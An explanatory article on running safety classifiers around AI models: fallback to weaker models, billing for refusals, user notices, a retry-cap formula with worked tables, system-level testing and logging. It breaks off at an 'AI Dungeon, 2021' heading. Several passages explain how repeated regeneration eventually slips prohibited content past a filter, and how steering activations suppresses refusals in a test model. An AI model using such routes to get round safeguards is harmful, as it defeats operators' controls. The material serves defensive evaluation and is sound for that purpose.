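Continuing the partial reply carries a risk that starting afresh avoids, because the stronger model's opening may already contain useful parts of a dangerous answer, and the weaker model may go on in the same direction. The service passes on only the partial reply's text, leaving out unfinished tool calls and the first model's private reasoning. This does not remove harmful text, so an operator is better off without streaming where the opening itself could do damage.

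After a fallback, later turns in the conversation go straight to the fallback model for about an hour, as long as the developer's requests keep fallback switched on. The flagged message is usually still in the conversation, so the stronger model's classifier would otherwise predictably decline again at every turn, adding delay and sometimes cost. To remember the choice, Anthropic stores the name of the model that answered and a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the conversation so far. It doesn't store the messages for this purpose. The routing isn't guaranteed, so the developer's program must be able to handle requests going to the stronger model again at any point.

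The drawback is that harmless follow-up questions also go to the weaker model. Someone who asks about a computer virus and then wants help with a cover letter will get the letter from Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's apps, the weaker model stays selected for the rest of the conversation, but the user can switch back at any time.

### Who pays for a refused request

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic charged nothing for input if a classifier blocked the request before any output (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). It has since begun to charge for such refusals in the three categories marked "Yes" in the table. It does so to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and as of September 2026 it charges only where it measured few false positives. Customers whose cybersecurity work triggers a block before any output still pay nothing for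 the refusal.

At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a refused prompt of 1,000 tokens costs one cent. An attacker who sends 100,000 such prompts pays $1,000, which may discourage a hobbyist but not a well-funded group. A biologist whose harmless question the classifier blocks by mistake also pays, but one cent is unlikely to bother them.

If the block comes partway through a reply, Anthropic charges for the input and the text already streamed, whatever the category of the block. The fallback model's answer is billed separately at that model's rates.

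Switching models would normally add another cost. A service can keep a processed form of the conversation in a prompt cache, so that the model needn't process all of it again at each turn. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* explains that each model has its own cache, so after a switch the service has to write the whole conversation to the new model's cache. Bricken and colleagues put the price of writing to a five-minute cache at 1.25 times the normal input price, and the price of reading from it at 0.1 times. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, the switch would cost as much as 125,000 ordinary input tokens, compared with 10,000 if the conversation were already in that model's cache.

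Anthropic refunds the difference with most of its models. The refusal includes a credit code, which a developer who writes the retry by hand must return within five minutes with the prompt unchanged. The built-in fallback does this automatically.

### Clearing a refused turn

A language model doesn't retain earlier requests, so a chat application normally sends the whole conversation again with every new message. If a refused message stays in the history, the classifier will check it again at the next turn. A user whose question about a pesticide triggered a block may then get another refusal after asking when to plant tomatoes.

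Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that caused the refusal, or to clear the history, before continuing with the same model. Clearing the history is easy to program, but the user loses the whole conversation because of one message. It is usually better to delete only the refused message and any partial reply, and keep the earlier turns.

Deleting the message may not be enough, because Anthropic's checks also cover web pages, files and saved memories that the model reads. A practical rule is to return to the last turn that passed and discard everything added since, including files and search results. If the next harmless message is still blocked, the cause is probably something older, such as a saved memory, and the application has to remove it or start a new conversation without it.

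After a successful fallback, the application can keep the refused message, because the new model's answer would make little sense without it. The conversation should stay with the fallback model. A user who switches back to the stronger model may trigger the same safeguard again, so Anthropic suggests editing the original message first. If the handover happened mid-reply, the developer should keep the text and the handover marker but drop the first model's private reasoning and unfinished tool calls.

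After regenerating a blocked answer, the application should save only the version that the filter released, since a blocked draft in the history could trigger the filter again or influence later answers.

### What to tell the user

A good notice states that a check blocked the output, roughly why, what the service has provided instead and what the user can do next. It shouldn't accuse the user, because the model may have produced the content by accident or the filter may have blocked it by mistake. Someone who asked for a picture of a picnic should see "We couldn't show this picture because it may contain nudity" rather than "Your request violates our policy", which unfairly blames the request.

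In Anthropic's apps, users see a notice that the model has switched and a label on the answer with the new model's name. If they turn automatic switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to a less capable model. OpenAI began rerouting GPT-5.3-Codex requests before all its products could show a notice. At one point, only a test version of its command-line tool showed one, and the company promised to add it to the others within days.

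Anthropic also tried a hidden safeguard. Fable 5 launched with restrictions on requests to help develop leading language models, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The system card, which thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes, explained that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model in these cases. Anthropic would instead make the answers less effective without telling the user, for example by modifying the prompt or by using steering vectors, which shift the model's internal activations. (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users when their*, describes the measure as a silent switch to a less capable model, which doesn't fit the system card.)

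AI researchers objected strongly, and within 48 hours Anthropic apologized and announced that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to build because attackers can probe it, so it has to be robust. Anthropic said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly, and so launch quickly with very few false positives.

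The argument about probing has some force, since attackers can learn from each visible block which wording fails. But the people affected by a hidden safeguard can't allow for it. A programmer may spend days looking for a bug that the service introduced, and a researcher may publish a misleading measurement of the model. Even an ordinary refusal can distort a test if nobody notices it. The UK AI Security Institute warns in *Fallbacks*, a guide to its testing software, that a refusal typically scores zero, just like a genuine failure at the task. Users also can't report mistakes they don't know about, so the operator loses one of its best sources of information about false blocks.

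A silent retry with an unchanged prompt is much less serious. A user who asks for a picnic gets an ordinary picture of a picnic from the same model. But the retry lengthens the wait and may add to the bill, so the operator should at least mention the practice in its help pages and say who pays for the blocked attempt.

Steering and rewriting call for a notice beside the result, because the user receives something different from what the prompt would normally produce. Without one, a swimwear designer whose images keep showing more clothing than requested might spend an afternoon rewording the prompt. A short note that the service adjusted the picture after a safety check would explain the change without revealing the classifier's score or threshold.

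## How many times to regenerate

Each time the program regenerates after a block, it raises the chance that the user gets an acceptable answer, but also the chance that the filter misses a prohibited one. The first increase is much larger if the block was bad luck, but the two are close enough to be a concern if the prompt tends to produce prohibited content. The program can't directly tell which kind of prompt it has, though the number of blocks so far is good evidence.

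### The retry formula

Take a single prompt, and let p be the probability that a draw for it is prohibited. The filter releases a prohibited draw that it misses, which happens with probability p(1 − r), or a permitted draw that it correctly lets through, with probability (1 − p)(1 − f). The total probability of release is

s = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)

The program stops at the first released draw, or after K draws if the filter blocks them all. To deliver a prohibited output on the third draw, for example, the filter has to block two draws and then miss one, which has probability (1 − s)² × p(1 − r). Adding up the first, second and later draws gives

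p(1 − r) × [1 + (1 − s) + (1 − s)² + … + (1 − s)^(K − 1)]

This is a geometric series, and it simplifies to

probability of delivering prohibited content = [p(1 − r) / s] × [1 − (1 − s)^K]

The first bracket is the share of released outputs that are prohibited, which doesn't depend on K. The second is the probability that the user gets any answer within K draws. So for a given prompt, allowing more draws raises the chance that the user gets an answer but doesn't change the chance that the answer is prohibited.

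*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the same formula for a different problem, picking a correct answer from several attempts with an imperfect checker. If a is the probability that an attempt is both correct and accepted, N attempts succeed with probability (a/s)[1 − (1 − s)^N]. Replacing "correct and accepted" with "prohibited and released" gives the formula above. The paper tests mathematics, science and coding tasks but doesn't apply the formula to safety filters, so this substitution extends its result.

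In Iyengar's version, the program makes all the attempts and then picks at random among those the checker accepts. The proof shows that this gives each output the same probability as taking the first accepted attempt. A service can therefore generate several attempts at once to save time, although it will spend compute on attempts it doesn't need.

### An ordinary prompt and a leaning one

Suppose the filter catches 95% of prohibited outputs and wrongly blocks 1% of permitted ones. Suppose also that an ordinary prompt produces prohibited content in 1% of draws, and a leaning prompt in 90%. The probability that a draw passes the filter, s, is then 0.0005 + 0.9801 = 0.9806 for the ordinary prompt and 0.045 + 0.099 = 0.144 for the leaning prompt.

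| Draws allowed | Ordinary prompt: no answer | Ordinary prompt: prohibited content delivered | Leaning prompt: no answer | Leaning prompt: prohibited content delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.94% | 0.050% | 85.6% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 0.038% | 0.051% | 73.3% | 8.4% |
| 3 | 0.0007% | 0.051% | 62.7% | 11.6% |
| 5 | Almost 0% | 0.051% | 46.0% | 16.9% |
| No limit | 0% | 0.051% | 0% | 31.3% |

With the ordinary prompt, one retry removes 98% of the failures to answer and adds almost no risk. A second retry brings the failure rate below 0.001%, but the first leaves few failures to remove.

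With the leaning prompt, allowing up to five draws nearly quadruples the risk and still leaves 46% of users without an answer. If each draw takes 10 seconds, users wait 38 seconds on average, and those who get no answer wait 50. The ordinary prompt needs only 1.02 draws on average.

The limit of 31% is 0.045 divided by 0.144. It depends heavily on the catch rate, and would fall to 8.3% if the filter caught 99% of prohibited draws. The false-block rate hardly affects it, and even if the filter wrongly blocked 10% of permitted draws, the limit would only rise to 33%.

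### Choosing a cap

Suppose that 1% of a service's prompts are leaning. A block is 44 times as likely with a leaning prompt (85.6%) as with an ordinary one (1.94%), so each block multiplies the odds that the prompt is leaning by 44. The odds start at 1 to 99. After one block they are 44 to 99, a probability of 31%. After two blocks they are about 20 to 1, or 95%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) apply the same reasoning to code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. In their model, a program generates solutions to a task until one passes the tests, and each failure makes it more likely that the task is hard. With the values they observed for Llama 3.1 8B, 42% of tasks are hard at the start, and their formula gives 83% for the tasks that remain after one failure. On a hard task, an attempt has a 13% chance of being correct and a 22% chance of being wrong but passing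 the tests anyway. After one failure, a solution that passes next is still more likely to be right than wrong, because some of the remaining tasks are easy. After two failures, 97% of the remaining tasks are hard, and a solution that passes next is more likely to be wrong.

For the safety filter, it helps to count what each additional draw achieves over a million requests, 10,000 of them leaning:

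| Draw | Requests that reach it | Permitted answers it adds | Prohibited outputs it adds | Permitted answers per prohibited output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000,000 | 971,289 | 945 | 1,028 |
| Second | 27,766 | 19,671 | 395 | 50 |
| Third | 7,700 | 1,091 | 330 | 3.3 |
| Fourth | 6,279 | 628 | 282 | 2.2 |

If delivering one prohibited output is as bad as leaving 10 users without an acceptable answer, the service should allow one retry, because the second draw is worth making and the third isn't. The same cap is right if a prohibited output is as bad as anywhere from 3.3 to 50 lost answers, so the operator needs only a rough estimate. If it is as bad as 100 lost answers, the service should stop at the first block. If it is as bad as 2,000, the service shouldn't answer these requests at all with this filter. Stroebl and colleagues also find that the best number of attempts can be zero.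 The table leaves out computing and waiting, which are further reasons to stop early.

The cap also depends on how many prompts lean:

| Share of prompts that lean | Chance that the prompt leans after one block | After two blocks | Retries if a miss is as bad as 10 lost answers | Retries if it is as bad as 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 16% | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 4% | 66% | 2 | 1 |
| 1% | 31% | 95% | 1 | 0 |
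| 10% | 83% | 99.5% | 0 | 0 |

An image tool for cookbooks might therefore allow two retries, while a tool for swimwear designers with the same filter allows none. For a general service whose operator doesn't know the mix of requests, one retry seems a sensible default if a filter miss would be embarrassing rather than dangerous.

An operator can use its own logs to check its guess about the mix of prompts. In the 1% example, the filter releases 97% of first draws, 72% of second draws and 18% of third draws. If all prompts carried the same risk, all three rates would be equal. The 16-seed test by Friedrich and colleagues showed that real prompts don't fall neatly into two groups. But the release rate falls with any mix, because the prompts most likely to pass are the least likely to need another draw.

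These figures assume the program redraws from the same model with the same prompt. Steering the draw or falling back to another model changes p, so the operator has to measure p separately for those draws.

### Setting the threshold and the cap together

Retries make a strict threshold more practical, because a second draw can replace a permitted output that the filter blocked by mistake. Suppose the operator lowers the threshold, which raises the catch rate to 99% and the false-block rate to 5%. With one retry, the ordinary prompt goes unanswered 0.35% of the time and delivers prohibited content 0.011% of the time, compared with 1.94% and 0.050% at the original threshold without a retry. The leaning prompt delivers prohibited content 1.7% of the time instead of 4.5%. The strict filter with a retry is better in every respect except computation, which rises by only about 6% on ordinary prompts.

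Iyengar found a similar pattern with an AI agent that fixes bugs in real software, where a second model scored each proposed fix. When the agent had only one attempt, rejecting fixes that scored below 0.5 reduced the share of resolved bugs from 32.5% to 25.1%, because there was no other fix to use when a good one was rejected. It worked best to use no check with one attempt, a lenient check with two, and a stricter check with four or more. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) makes the general point that how far a sampling method falls short of the ideal depends on both the generator and the checker.

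### Which outputs the user receives

Drawing until an output passes a test is an old statistical method called rejection sampling. Suppose each draw passes the filter with probability s, and the model produces a particular passing picture with probability a. The user receives that picture on the first draw with probability a, on the second with probability (1 − s) × a, and so on. Without a cap on the number of draws, these probabilities add up to a/s. Every picture that passes is therefore 1/s times as likely as it was without the filter, and users never receive a picture that the filter blocks.

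This is the model's original distribution conditional on passing the filter. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) shows that no other distribution that avoids all blocked outputs is closer to the original. The paper measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average, over released outputs, of the natural logarithm of the factor by which each one's probability has increased. That factor is always 1/s, so the divergence is −ln s, measured in nats. It is 0.02 nats for the ordinary prompt, a change nobody would notice, and 1.94 nats for the leaning prompt. Capping the number of regenerations changes how often users get an answer, but not the distribution of the answers they get.

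Regeneration multiplies the probability of every output that passes the filter by the same factor, so it preserves the proportions among those outputs. If the model draws picnics with a dog twice as often as picnics with a cat, and the filter treats both alike, users will still receive twice as many pictures with dogs. According to *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025), conditioning is the only method that preserves all these proportions.

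Blocking forbidden words while the model writes, as Ippolito and colleagues did with copied sequences, changes how often permitted texts appear relative to one another. Kim and colleagues give the example of a filter that bans the word "malaria". A model that has written that mosquitoes raise the risk of something will often write "malaria" next. Regeneration discards the whole text, so users receive fewer texts with this opening. If the software blocks only the word, the opening stays as common as before and the model has to finish the sentence with a less suitable word.

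Preserving the proportions takes extra computation, since the program needs 1/s draws on average, where s is the share of draws that pass. In one experiment by Kim and colleagues, a short text had to contain a particular string, and only 0.23% of the model's draws did, so each success took about 435 draws. They first trained the model to satisfy the requirement more often, then applied rejection sampling to its output.

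### What builds up among the released outputs

A program that redraws until the filter passes a picture will release either a picture that meets the operator's rule or a prohibited one that the filter is bad at recognizing. Suppose that 200 draws for a leaning image prompt contain 160 with obvious nudity, 20 with a small explicit detail in the background and 20 acceptable pictures. If the filter misses 2 of the 160 and 7 of the 20 with a small detail, it still catches 95% of the prohibited pictures. However, pictures with a small detail make up 78% of the prohibited pictures released, compared with 11% of those drawn. A reviewer who examines only blocked pictures will rarely see one with a small detail.

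Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, include this effect in a guarantee against copying. They split the training data into two halves and train a model on each, so if a protected work appears only once in the data, one of the two models was not trained on it. Their program draws outputs from a third, main model. It accepts an output only if the main model gives it at most 2^k times the probability that each of the other two gives it, for a limit k that the operator chooses. It redraws until an output passes, with no cap on the number of attempts.

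With regeneration, the probability of delivering a copy can be up to 2^k/ν times what it would be for the model without access, where ν is the share of draws that pass. If half the draws pass, this limit is twice the 2^k that applies to a single output, and if 14.4% pass, as with the leaning prompt, it is about seven times as high. Lowering k makes the test stricter but also lowers ν, so beyond a certain point it no longer improves the guarantee.

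Permitted content becomes rarer if the filter tends to flag it. Suppose half the acceptable pictures for "people at a swimming pool" include women, and the filter wrongly blocks 20% of these but only 2% of the others. Out of 1,000 acceptable pictures, it releases 400 with women and 490 without, so women appear in 45% of the released pictures instead of 50%. Without regeneration, 110 users would get a refusal, and some would complain. With regeneration, they get a different picture and have no reason to report the bias. An operator can still find it by comparing released pictures with a sample taken before filtering.

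### Testing the independence assumption

The formula assumes that the draws for one prompt are independent and share the same r and f. It also requires each prompt's own p, and an average over many prompts can be very misleading. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from one maths test set 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, 10 attempts would solve 96% of them. With the problems' actual success rates, 10 attempts would solve only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

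Stroebl and colleagues generated 200 solutions for each of a set of programming tasks, accepted the first that passed the basic tests, and checked it with a much larger set of tests. The later the accepted solution came, the more likely it was to be wrong. If the harm from a wrong solution was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best cap was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even if computing was free. The increase in wrong solutions was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and gradual for the Code Llama models, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. They also assumed that their tests never rejected a correct solution, so the experiment supports the argument about mixed prompts but provides no evidence about false blocks.

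The catch rate can also vary between prompts. When Iyengar compared eight AI judges on 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems, a third of the answers got past at least six of the judges. The judges rechecked the same answers rather than new draws, but the result suggests that some kinds of error get past most checkers. If a leaning prompt keeps producing pictures of a kind that the filter catches only half the time, the first draw delivers prohibited content 45% of the time, and unlimited retries raise this to 82%.

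A vote among several judges is not a reliable fix either. On the mathematics problems, taking the majority of nine verdicts raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of difficult science questions, it cut that share by a quarter. Operators therefore have to test a combination of filters on their own content before trusting it.

A filter can also wrongly block every draw for certain prompts. Redrawing would not have helped a user who asked ChatGPT about David Mayer while the name was on its list. Suppose the filter's 1% false-block rate comes entirely from 1% of harmless prompts, on which it blocks every draw. Three draws then leave about 1% of requests unanswered, instead of the 0.0007% in the table. The extra draws do little harm in this case, but they waste time and money.

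Finally, a retry may not produce a new output. A cache can return the blocked output again, and at a low temperature a text model may write nearly the same reply. Iyengar's formula doesn't account for near-duplicates. Before measuring failures, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) checked that its repeated draws were real rather than copies of one output, and an operator should do the same with its retries.

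Most of these departures make retries less useful or more dangerous than the formula predicts, so a cap calculated from average rates is best treated as a maximum.

### The "try again" button

A user who presses "try again" after a block runs the same loop, with no cap unless the operator sets one. If the program makes up to two draws for each press, five presses allow 10 draws. The leaning prompt then delivers prohibited content about 25% of the time, instead of the 8.4% the operator planned for, so the cap has to include the draws that users start.

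A user who wants prohibited content can do more damage, because this user also throws away the permitted answers. The loop then ends only when the filter misses something, and the chance of that within N draws is

1 − [1 − p(1 − r)]^N

The chance of getting at least one harmful reply approaches 100% as the number of draws grows. With the leaning prompt, it reaches 90% after 50 draws. With the ordinary prompt, at 0.05% per draw, it reaches 39% after 1,000. In the 10,000-draw experiment by Angell and colleagues, a single harmful reply was likewise enough for a query to count.

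Counting blocks may not detect this, because with the ordinary prompt the filter releases 98% of the draws, so the user mostly discards answers that passed. The operator also needs to limit how often one account can regenerate the same request, whether or not the filter blocked anything. Small changes to the wording, such as an added comma, shouldn't reset the count.

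## Testing the whole system and running it

The retry calculations used guessed rates. To measure the real rates, an operator has to send requests through the complete service, including the model, filter, retries and fallback, and count what users would receive. A test of the classifier alone scores one output at a time, so it doesn't show how the model, retries and fallback affect those counts.

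### What to measure

Take the earlier example of a million harmless requests, 1% of which lean toward prohibited content. The filter catches 95% of prohibited draws and wrongly blocks 1% of permitted ones, the service allows one retry, and each draw takes 10 seconds. Per request, the results are:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Prohibited content delivered | 1,340 requests (0.13%) |
| Permitted requests left unanswered | 7,700 requests (0.77%) |
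| Retries per request | 0.028 |
| Added delay | None for 97.2% of requests, 10 seconds for 2.8% |

In about 7,400 of the 7,700 unanswered requests, the model produced prohibited content twice and the filter correctly blocked it both times. A classifier test would count these blocks as successes, even though the users asked for something permitted and got nothing. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help them, but using a safer model or steering its second attempt might.

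The added delay averages only 0.28 seconds, but about 28,000 people wait twice as long as everyone else. An operator should therefore record the 99th percentile of the added delay (10 seconds here) as well as the average.

In its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card*, OpenAI (2025) reported two measures of this kind for the image generator built into GPT-4o. It turned thousands of adversarial conversations into an automatic test of the full system, and recorded how often the system avoided prohibited output and how often it avoided refusing a permitted request. With blocks on prompts and outputs only, the system scored 95.5% on the first measure and 94.1% on the second. When the chat model could also refuse, the scores were 97.1% and 85.6%. Wrong refusals therefore rose from 5.9% to 14.4%, which the first score alone does not show.

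For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI sorted the results of adversarial prompts into safe pictures, blocks, and unsafe pictures that would have reached the user. The last group made up 1.41% for one version of the model, called Flare, and 1.64% for the earlier Images 2.0. Better filtering doesn't seem to be the reason, because the share of results blocked, out of all those that weren't safe pictures, was 93.2% with Flare and 93.4% with Images 2.0. The newer model produced safe pictures more often, 79.4% of the time compared with 75.2%. (Some of the blocks may have been mistakes, which these figures can't separate out.)

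The operator should break every measure down by topic, by language and, for pictures, by the group of people shown. Suppose 0.1% of all requests end in prohibited content, but the rate is 2% in a language with 2% of the traffic. That language accounts for 40% of the failures, and its users face a rate more than 30 times everyone else's. To compare groups of people fairly, a tester can write pairs of prompts that differ only in the person, such as a woman and a man at the same picnic. The tester can compare languages by translating one set of prompts into each.

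### How many draws a test needs

If a system fails with probability p on each draw, the chance of no failures in n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, so a tester who finds no failures in 3,000 draws can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. One failure would raise this limit to 0.16%, and three would raise it to 0.26%.

For a large service, 0.1% is a weak assurance:

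| Failure rate to rule out | Draws needed, with no failures | Failures a day at that rate, with ten million outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 10 |

At 10 seconds per output, one person would need about 830 hours, or five months of full-time work, to check the outputs for the third row. An operator who wants the same assurance for each language or topic also needs separate draws for each one.

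These numbers assume that every draw comes from a new prompt chosen at random from real traffic. Drawing 100 times from each of 30 prompts also gives 3,000 draws, but they are much weaker evidence about the service. If 1% of prompts always fail, 30 random prompts will include none of them 74% of the time. Repeated draws are still useful for measuring how likely individual prompts are to fail, which the operator needs to know to set the retry cap.

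Larsen offers some advice on the number of draws per prompt. He took the most common of a prompt's five labels at each temperature as the correct one, and calculated how often a smaller number of draws gave the same answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

| Temperature | One draw per prompt | Three draws per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
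| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

Larsen recommends one draw per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten for a test that mixes temperatures. He couldn't determine how many draws the higher temperatures need because he had only five per prompt at each temperature, and comparing all five with themselves always gives full agreement.

This advice suits a benchmark that measures the model's usual behavior, but people testing a filter also care about occasional failures. If a prompt produces prohibited content once in 20 draws, its most common label will almost certainly be a refusal, and three draws have only a 14% chance of producing that content at least once.

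### How far to trust the labels

Larsen had two language models, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, label the same 35,005 replies as refusals, partial answers or full compliance. They agreed on 89.1%, which sounds good. But most of the replies were refusals, so two judges handing out labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed on 71.2%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (89.1 − 71.2) / (100 − 71.2) = 0.62

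A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. By a common convention, 0.62 counts as substantial agreement.

The judges agreed much less on full compliance, the category that matters most. Llama labeled 1,955 replies as full compliance and Claude labeled 2,915. They agreed on 1,417, or 41% of the 3,453 replies that at least one of them put in this category. The measured rate of full compliance for the same set of replies was therefore 5.6% with Llama and 8.3% with Claude. Larsen didn't have people label a sample, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate.

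An operator who compares two versions of a service should at least use the same judge for both. If failures are rare, people can also check every output the judge flags, which removes its false alarms from the count. A judge that flags 0.6% of 30,000 outputs leaves only 180 to read. To find failures the judge missed, people also have to read a random sample of the outputs it passed.

### Sampling from a less safe model

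Suppose a language model gives a harmful reply to a query once in 10,000 draws. A tester who draws 500 replies will find no harmful ones 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues can estimate rates this low from 500 draws with importance sampling, an old statistical method for rare events. They draw replies from a deliberately less safe version of the model, then correct the estimate for the difference between the two versions.

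The correction gives each harmful reply a weight, equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one:

estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

Here k is the number of draws, p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and unsafe models give to reply x, and h(x) is 1 if a judge finds the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe model gives a harmful reply one time in five, 500 draws will contain about 100 harmful replies. In the simplest case, each harmful reply has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's true rate.

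In practice, the weights differ from reply to reply, and a few very large ones can ruin the estimate. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the unsafe model close to the original:

1. They find the direction in the model's internal activations that separates refusals from other replies, and push the activations along it to make refusals less likely.
2. They mix the unsafe model's probability for each next token with the original's, or let the unsafe model write only the opening.
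3. They try different strengths of push, mixtures and lengths of opening on a tenth of the queries, and choose the combination that should give the most stable estimates.
4. They draw from this version for every query and calculate the weighted average.

On harmful queries, the method's estimates from 1,000 draws generally agreed with ordinary counts from 10,000. Across all the paper's experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer draws than ordinary sampling. The comparison with ordinary counts leaves out queries that produced no harmful reply in 10,000 draws, so the method's accuracy is less certain for the rarest failures. For one query, the paper estimates a probability of five in a trillion, which is too low to check by counting.

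The tester needs the model's weights, which rules out most operators who rent a model. The unsafe version must also be able to produce every harmful reply that the original can, or the estimate will be too low. A judge's mistakes can distort this estimate more than an ordinary count. An everyday refusal is more likely under the original model than under the unsafe one, so its weight in the estimate is above 1. If the judge wrongly flags a single refusal among 500 sampled replies, it adds at least 0.2 percentage points to an estimate that should be 0.01%.

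Angell and colleagues measure the model without an output filter. A builder could include the filter by setting h(x) to 1 only if the reply is prohibited and the filter releases it. The unsafe model would then have to produce many prohibited replies that get past the filter, which it might not do if its harmful replies are mostly blatant.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Even accurate rates for a thousand test queries don't cover the unusual queries that arrive after launch. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely the worst query in a much larger set is to produce the unwanted behavior. They measure that probability for each test query, take the ten highest values, and extrapolate from the trend among them.

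The trend is a straight line when Jones and colleagues plot the score −log(−log p) for each probability p against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, gives reasons to expect such a line at the top end of many distributions. A straight line means that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

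Suppose the worst of 100 queries fails one time in a million (10⁻⁶) and the worst of 1,000 fails one time in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the forecast assumes that it will keep doing so:

| Number of queries | Exponent | Failure rate of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | About 1 in 60 |

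To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

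Most of these tests used the probability of one particular sentence, which takes little computation but misses other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers drew 100 to 500 replies per query and looked for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were still accurate, and were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed in more than half its draws.

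The forecast assumes that later queries resemble the test queries. This assumption breaks if attackers learn from their failures or if many users suddenly arrive with a new purpose. The largest test also forecast to only about 1,000 times the sample size, so a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion is much more speculative. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation on live traffic, which keeps the sample up to date and can warn an operator before the first serious failure.

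The two methods can be combined, since importance sampling can supply the per-query probabilities that the forecast needs. Both papers test only language models, so the operator of an image service will probably have to rely on ordinary sampling and on checking the images it releases.

### What to log

A record of each block should let someone reconstruct what happened and repeat it. It should contain:

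- a request number, the time, and the product or interface the user was on
- the versions of the model, the filter and the written rule
- the prompt, the blocked output, the seed and the temperature
- whether the input or output check caused the block, and for which category or list entry
- the classifier's score and the threshold
- the draw number, what the program did next, and what the user finally received
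- the added delay, the language, and any appeal

The operator also needs a short record of every released output, since a count of blocks is hard to interpret without the total number of outputs. Prompts and blocked outputs can be very private, and the law may forbid keeping some of them, so the operator should decide in advance who may read them and when to delete them.

The user needs part of this record too. In a forum post, *API Issue*, a developer quotes an error from OpenAI's image interface that gives the request number, the stage ("output"), the category ("sexual") and an address for reporting mistakes. The developer had asked for six pictures at once and received none. The developer also reports that in other cases the service returned fewer pictures than requested without giving a reason. An operator who logs only whole requests would count a partly filled batch as a success, so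 each picture needs its own entry.

### Looking for misses among released outputs

The log of blocks can't contain the filter's misses, so people have to review some of the released outputs. A random sample is representative but inefficient, because if 0.1% of released outputs are misses, a reviewer finds about one per thousand outputs. Reviewing more of the outputs that scored just below the threshold finds more misses, but the operator then has to correct for the uneven sampling when estimating the overall miss rate.

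Suppose the filter releases a million outputs, 10,000 of them with scores just below the threshold. Reviewers check 1,000 of these and 1,000 of the other 990,000. They find 50 misses in the first group and one in the second. Scaled up to the full groups, that makes 500 misses near the threshold and 990 elsewhere. Reviewers who looked only near the threshold would have overlooked two thirds of the estimated total. However, the 990 comes from a single miss, and the true number could be from about 25 to 5,500, so reviewers should sample more of the second group.

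Outputs released after a retry also deserve extra attention. In the example of a million requests, about 0.1% of the outputs released on the first draw are prohibited, compared with 2% of those released on the second. Reviewers should not see the classifier's score, which might sway them. They should also review a sample of blocked outputs to measure how many were blocked by mistake.

### What an appeal can change

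A reviewer handling an appeal has to work out what went wrong. If the classifier misapplied the rule, the case belongs in the training data, and similar cases belong in the test set. If the classifier followed the rule and the result is still unreasonable, the rule is at fault. For example, a museum might appeal after a ban on nudity blocks a picture of a Greek statue. Retraining on the old labels would only reinforce the ban. Someone has to write an exception for classical art, relabel the affected examples, and then retrain.

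After any such change, the operator should rerun the whole-system test, including past failures. For example, an exception for statues may let through photographs edited to look like marble.

The number of appeals doesn't measure how many blocks were false, because many people give up without complaining, and others don't know there was anything to appeal because the program silently replaced their blocked output. But several appeals about the same word or subject are a good reason to review a sample of blocks involving it.

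### AI Dungeon, 2021

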